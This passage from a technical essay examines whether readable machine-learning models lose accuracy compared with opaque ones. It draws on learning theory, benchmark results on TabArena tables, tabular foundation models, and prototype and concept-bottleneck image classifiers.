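Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, applied this reasoning to interpretability without defining it. They assume only that someone has judged each model in a class readable or not, and that the learner then picks the readable model with the fewest training errors. The judgment can depend on the task and the audience, so Lipton's doubts about inherently readable models don't affect the argument. (They use two terms instead of three, and count the noise as part of the approximation error.)

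Dziugaite and colleagues mainly use the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. For straight lines on a two-feature chart it is three, since no line can separate the XOR pattern on four points. If a class has VC dimension $V$ and there are $m$ training cases, its estimation error is at most about $\sqrt{V/m}$, up to a constant. When $m$ is far larger than $V$ for the flexible class, its estimation error is already small, so restricting the class can leave accuracy unchanged or lower it, but can hardly raise it. With less data, a restriction can raise or lower accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that papers reporting a trade-off do not contradict papers reporting none.

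Readable models are at a particular disadvantage when a flexible class can fit the problem almost perfectly and the readable class can't. If the best model in a class has almost no error, the class's estimation error shrinks like $V/m$, much faster than the usual $\sqrt{V/m}$, where $V$ is the VC dimension and $m$ is the number of training cases. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, and the VC dimension is 100 for the flexible class and 10 for the readable one. Ignoring constants, the usual bound on estimation error is 0.10 for the flexible class and 0.03 for the readable one. With a near-perfect fit, the flexible class's bound falls to 0.01, while the readable class's stays at 0.03. The readable class then has the higher approximation error and may have the higher estimation error too.

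Limits on computing time can add to the loss of accuracy. Suppose a bank wants a set of three rules, each a list of yes/no conditions joined by "and", and knows that some such set fits its data perfectly. Finding one is intractable in the worst case, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. A less readable formula is easy to find. With 30 yes/no features there are 60 possible conditions, which gives 216,000 ways to join three of them with "or". A program can keep all of these statements that are true of every approved applicant, then approve anyone who satisfies them all. This formula can express anything the three rules can, but it may have thousands of parts, and the bank needs more data to learn it reliably.

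A bank can't use the analysis to predict how large its own gap will be. The analysis also requires that models be judged readable or not independently of the training data. An analyst who trains an additive model, dislikes one of its curves and tries again breaks this condition, although experts are supposed to use such models this way. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) adopts the same approach and defines the trade-off as the case where no readable model is among the accurate ones, so that choosing a readable model means losing accuracy.

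Billa and colleagues found that, among their transparent methods for predicting numbers, symbolic regression did exceptionally well on small datasets but did worse relative to the others as the datasets grew. Its formulas stayed short even with more cases, and giving the search more time did not help. They suspect that the penalty on long formulas was too strict for large datasets, which would fit the theory's account of approximation error.

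### Results on individual tables

In TabArena's appendix, Erickson and colleagues list the result of every model on every dataset, which makes it possible to test the argument about noise. The table below compares the tuned linear model and the tuned EBM with the best other model. It leaves out ensembles of several configurations and uses default settings for two foundation models that had no tuning. Higher AUC and lower RMSE are better.

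| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| Bank marketing | AUC | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.766 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Customer churn | AUC | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Software defects (jm1) | AUC | 0.724 | 0.734 | 0.776 |
| Vehicle coupons | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.851 |
| Employee access | AUC | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
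| Health insurance costs | RMSE | 6,085 | 4,500 | 4,508 |
| Diamond prices | RMSE | 1,143 | 614 | 521 |
| Airfoil noise | RMSE | 4.750 | 1.955 | 1.112 |
| Protein structure | RMSE | 5.188 | 4.234 | 2.912 |

The first three rows are what Rudin would expect. Nobody can say for certain who will develop diabetes, accept a bank's offer or miss a payment, and on these datasets the EBM's AUC is within 0.005 of the best model's. On the diabetes data, AUC varies by about 0.023 from one split to another, so a difference of 0.003 means little.

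By contrast, the loss is large on the airfoil noise data, where the EBM's error is 76% higher than the best model's. The data are wind-tunnel measurements of the sound from a section of wing, with five features, including frequency and air speed. Physics largely determines the sound, so there is little random variation to hide a model's mistakes. The EBM can combine features only in pairs, and the sound probably depends on three or more at once.

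Comparing logistic regression with the best opaque model can exaggerate the loss of accuracy from using a readable model. On the churn data, the gap between the two is 0.116, but the EBM, which is also readable, closes 0.108 of it. About 93% of the apparent loss therefore comes from limiting the model to straight lines rather than from making it readable. The EBM closes 85% of the gap between the linear model and the best one on diamond prices, but only 42% on protein structure.

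TabArena's 30 two-class datasets offer a check on whether these examples are representative. On 20 of them, no model other than the EBM reaches an AUC of 0.9, which is a rough sign that the data are noisy. On these 20, the EBM trails the best other model by a median of 0.010. It is within 0.02 on 17 of them, and it is narrowly ahead on one, which is about predicting which customers are good credit risks. These figures slightly overstate the EBM's shortfall, because picking the best of more than a dozen other models by test score favors those that scored well by luck.

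The median gap on the ten cleaner datasets is 0.008, no larger than on the noisier ones. But the EBM has less error on the cleaner datasets, so the median gap is about 12% of that error (one minus its AUC), compared with about 5% on the noisier datasets. Whether noise narrows the gap therefore depends on whether one measures it in absolute terms or relative to the error. A bank that counts extra mistakes per thousand applicants would see little difference between the two groups of datasets, while a leaderboard that uses relative error would show a clear difference.

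The EBM loses more accuracy when the task is to predict numbers. Across the 13 regression datasets, the best other model's RMSE is a median of 13% lower than the EBM's. The EBM has the lowest error on health insurance costs and is within 1% of the best model on food delivery times. But noise does not always keep the gap small. Wine quality scores come from human tasters and are surely noisy, yet the best model's error on them is also 13% lower than the EBM's.

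### Three noisy tables with large gaps

Software defects, vehicle coupons and employee access are the exceptions among the 20 noisier datasets, with gaps of 0.042 to 0.044.

The employee dataset records who received access to a company's computer systems, and its features are mostly codes for categories such as roles and managers. CatBoost, which has a special method for handling such categories, scores highest at 0.883. The tuned random forest and the EBM both score 0.841, and logistic regression scores slightly higher. Most of CatBoost's lead over the EBM therefore seems to come from how it handles the codes, not from its opacity. An additive model that handled them better might recover part of the difference.

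On software defects, several opaque neural networks do no better than the EBM. The best performers are two tabular foundation models and a network that predicts from similar training cases. Nearest-neighbour prediction, usually among the worst methods on TabArena, scores 0.730 here, almost matching the EBM. Very similar pieces of code probably share the same label, and the EBM's sum of curves is poorly suited to representing thousands of individual similarities.

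The task in the coupon data is to predict whether a driver would accept a coupon for a bar or restaurant. Boosted trees and most of the neural networks beat the EBM by 0.015 to 0.045 in AUC, so the gap doesn't depend on one program's method. The driver's decision probably depends on combinations of factors, such as the type of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car. Of the three, these data on human choices are the clearest case of opaque models finding a real pattern that an additive model misses, so a low AUC for the EBM does not prove that the remaining variation is noise.

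### Foundation models on noisy data

Rudin's claim that networks cannot make progress on noisy problems needs a test on the models of 2026. Grabocka (2026), in *FTFM*, reports results for five recent tabular foundation models on TabArena's classification datasets, using the same splits. Three of the noisier tables give a direct comparison:

| Dataset | EBM (2025) | Best other tuned model (2025) | Five foundation models (2026) |
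|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.839 | 0.842 | 0.839–0.842 |
| German credit | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.793–0.806 |
| Blood donation | 0.743 | 0.754 | 0.750–0.757 |

After a year of rapid progress, the best new model gained nothing on the diabetes table and only 0.011 and 0.003 on the other two. These gains are far smaller than the variation between splits of such small tables. This supports Rudin's prediction, though three tables is a small sample and the five models do not include the newest, TabPFN-3.5.

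The large gains came on the two nearly solved datasets that Prior Labs singles out. The leading models have AUCs above 0.997 on both, while the tuned EBM has 0.975 on hazelnut spread and 0.962 on Polish bankruptcies.

Irreducible noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make. Nobody knows that rule, so any estimate of the noise based on existing models is only an upper limit. Near-perfect accuracy is more surprising for predicting bankruptcy than for detecting contaminants, because companies fail for reasons that their accounts don't show. A tuned random forest had an AUC of 0.935 on the bankruptcy data, and an analyst in 2025 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that noise caused most of the remaining error. A stronger model forecast bankruptcy almost perfectly by using a pattern that weaker models missed, though that pattern may reflect some quirk in how the dataset was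 put together.

### Predicting the gap from a dataset's properties

A bank would like to know in advance whether a readable model will be less accurate than an opaque one. The 90-dataset study regressed the accuracy gap on standard measurements of each dataset and found that five of them were statistically significant predictors.

Two measures describe how badly a straight line or flat surface separates the classes. The worse the separation, the larger the opaque models' lead in accuracy. This makes sense, but the study limited its transparent models to seven elements. An additive model can have a curved boundary, so it would do well on data like the churn table, where a straight line fails. Linear separability may therefore predict the accuracy lost by using very simple models better than it predicts the accuracy lost by using readable ones.

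The other three relate to noise and irrelevant information. The gap was smaller when more features were needed to represent the outcome and when more of the data was irrelevant to it. Both factors lowered the performance of opaque models more than that of transparent ones, and the researchers suggest that opaque models may pick up more of the noise. The third factor is the error rate of a method that copies the label of the nearest case. Both kinds of model performed worse when this rate was higher, but the researchers do not say whether the gap grew or shrank.

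Their practical advice does not fit their finding about irrelevant data, which they treat as a measure of noise. They recommend starting with transparent models and adding opaque ones if the application allows it, "the level of noise is high" and the data require complex modelling. But by their coefficients, high noise is a reason to expect less from an opaque model, so the advice would fit the results if it said "low" instead of "high".

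Other studies give little reason to trust such predictors. Billa and colleagues trained a random forest to predict, from a dataset's properties, how far one transparent method would beat another. This worked for most pairs of methods on regression datasets, but almost never on classification datasets. In regression, for example, linear models fell behind when the relationship was far from linear, and all the methods did about equally well when one feature was strongly correlated with the outcome. It was also easier in regression to predict how hard a dataset is for the methods on average. The dataset's properties explained 64% of the variation there, against 28% in classification. These results concern only the choice among transparent methods, and the accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models could be more or less predictable.

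Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, tried something similar with larger families of models on TabArena's 51 datasets. They tested hundreds of dataset properties and corrected for the number of tests, since some would otherwise appear to matter by chance. No property reliably predicted whether neural networks or trees would do better. One was associated with how far foundation models led other models, but it did not help predict the winner on a dataset left out of the analysis. The only useful predictor was how well a dataset's features predict one another, and it was useful only for comparing two foundation models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6.

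Herre and colleagues say that 51 datasets may be too few to reveal stable patterns. The 90-dataset study is not much larger, and it reports no test of its five predictors on new datasets. Its finding about noise agrees with the theory and with the relative errors on TabArena, so it is probably right on average, but it would poorly predict the loss of accuracy on any one dataset.

A bank can measure the gap more easily than predict it. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 needs no tuning and typically trains in about two seconds per thousand rows on a powerful graphics card. A bank with 10,000 past borrowers could therefore get a strong opaque benchmark in well under a minute, then compare the accuracy of an EBM or a small tree with it.

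### Images and text

Images and text combine the two worst conditions for simple models. The labels are nearly certain, since people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog, so noise explains few of the errors that a crude boundary makes. The raw features also mean very little individually. Nobody can interpret a limit on the brightness of one pixel the way a loan officer can interpret a limit on debt, and the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. This explains why the hyperblock method needed more than a million conditions to classify handwritten digits.

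Words are somewhat better features than pixels. A logistic regression on word counts can often sort news stories by topic, and people can read its weights. But it gives the same score to "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", so it is less accurate when the meaning depends on word order.

Researchers who want readable image models therefore let a neural network build the features and try to make the last step readable. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned prototypes. The network turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, $z$, and measures its distance from each prototype $p_j$. The similarity score is

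$$s_j = \max_{z} \log\frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and the maximum is over all patches in the image. The score is high if at least one patch closely resembles the prototype. The model adds up these scores with a weight for each one, much like a point score. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image of the right class, so a person can look at it. To identify a bird, the model can then show that its head resembles the head of a particular clay-coloured sparrow in the training data.

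In a test on photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet used ten prototypes for each species. With some underlying networks it was more accurate than the same network without prototypes, and with others it was less accurate, by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of several ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader then has thousands of prototypes to consider.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues, uses named concepts instead of prototypes. One network predicts attributes that people have labelled, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second model predicts the species from those attributes alone. On the same bird photographs, an ordinary network had an error of 17.5%, compared with about 20% for the concept model when both parts were trained together and 24% when they were trained separately. On knee X-rays, where the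 concepts were signs that radiologists already use to grade arthritis, the concept models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Restricting a model to named concepts causes little loss of accuracy if experts have already found the concepts that matter.

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so later methods use other AI models instead. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts and an image-and-text model to detect them. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, their model was about 72% accurate, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. For text classification, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy competitive with opaque models.

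On these results, a readable last step lowers accuracy by anywhere from nothing to several percentage points. Researchers dispute whether that step is really readable, because the network that produces the prototypes or concepts remains opaque. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues altered bird photographs in ways too small for people to see, and this made ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach. They also showed that the similarity scores can depend on how much an image file is compressed. A person who sees two similar heads side by side will assume that the network matched them for the reasons a person would, but it may not have.

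Concept models have a similar weakness. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that the pixels that determined the prediction of a concept often had no clear relation to it. This can happen because attributes occur together. If every bird in the data with a red wing also has a black beak, the network can predict the wing's colour from the beak.

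The concept scores can also carry hidden information. The first network usually outputs a probability for each concept, such as 0.83 for a red wing, and when both parts train together, small differences in these numbers can encode facts about the species that have nothing to do with wings. This may explain part of the advantage of joint training on the bird data, where it cut the error from 24% to 20%. It also undermines one of the main attractions of these models, that an expert can correct a wrong concept and get a better prediction. Rounding each concept to yes or no before the second step blocks most of this leakage but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

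The same trade-off appears with tabular data when a foundation model selects similar past borrowers or fits a local formula. A bank that distrusts the model's embedding can instead fit an EBM to income and debt, often with very little loss of accuracy. There is no easy alternative for images, because without the network's learned features, such as one for a beak, only the pixels remain.
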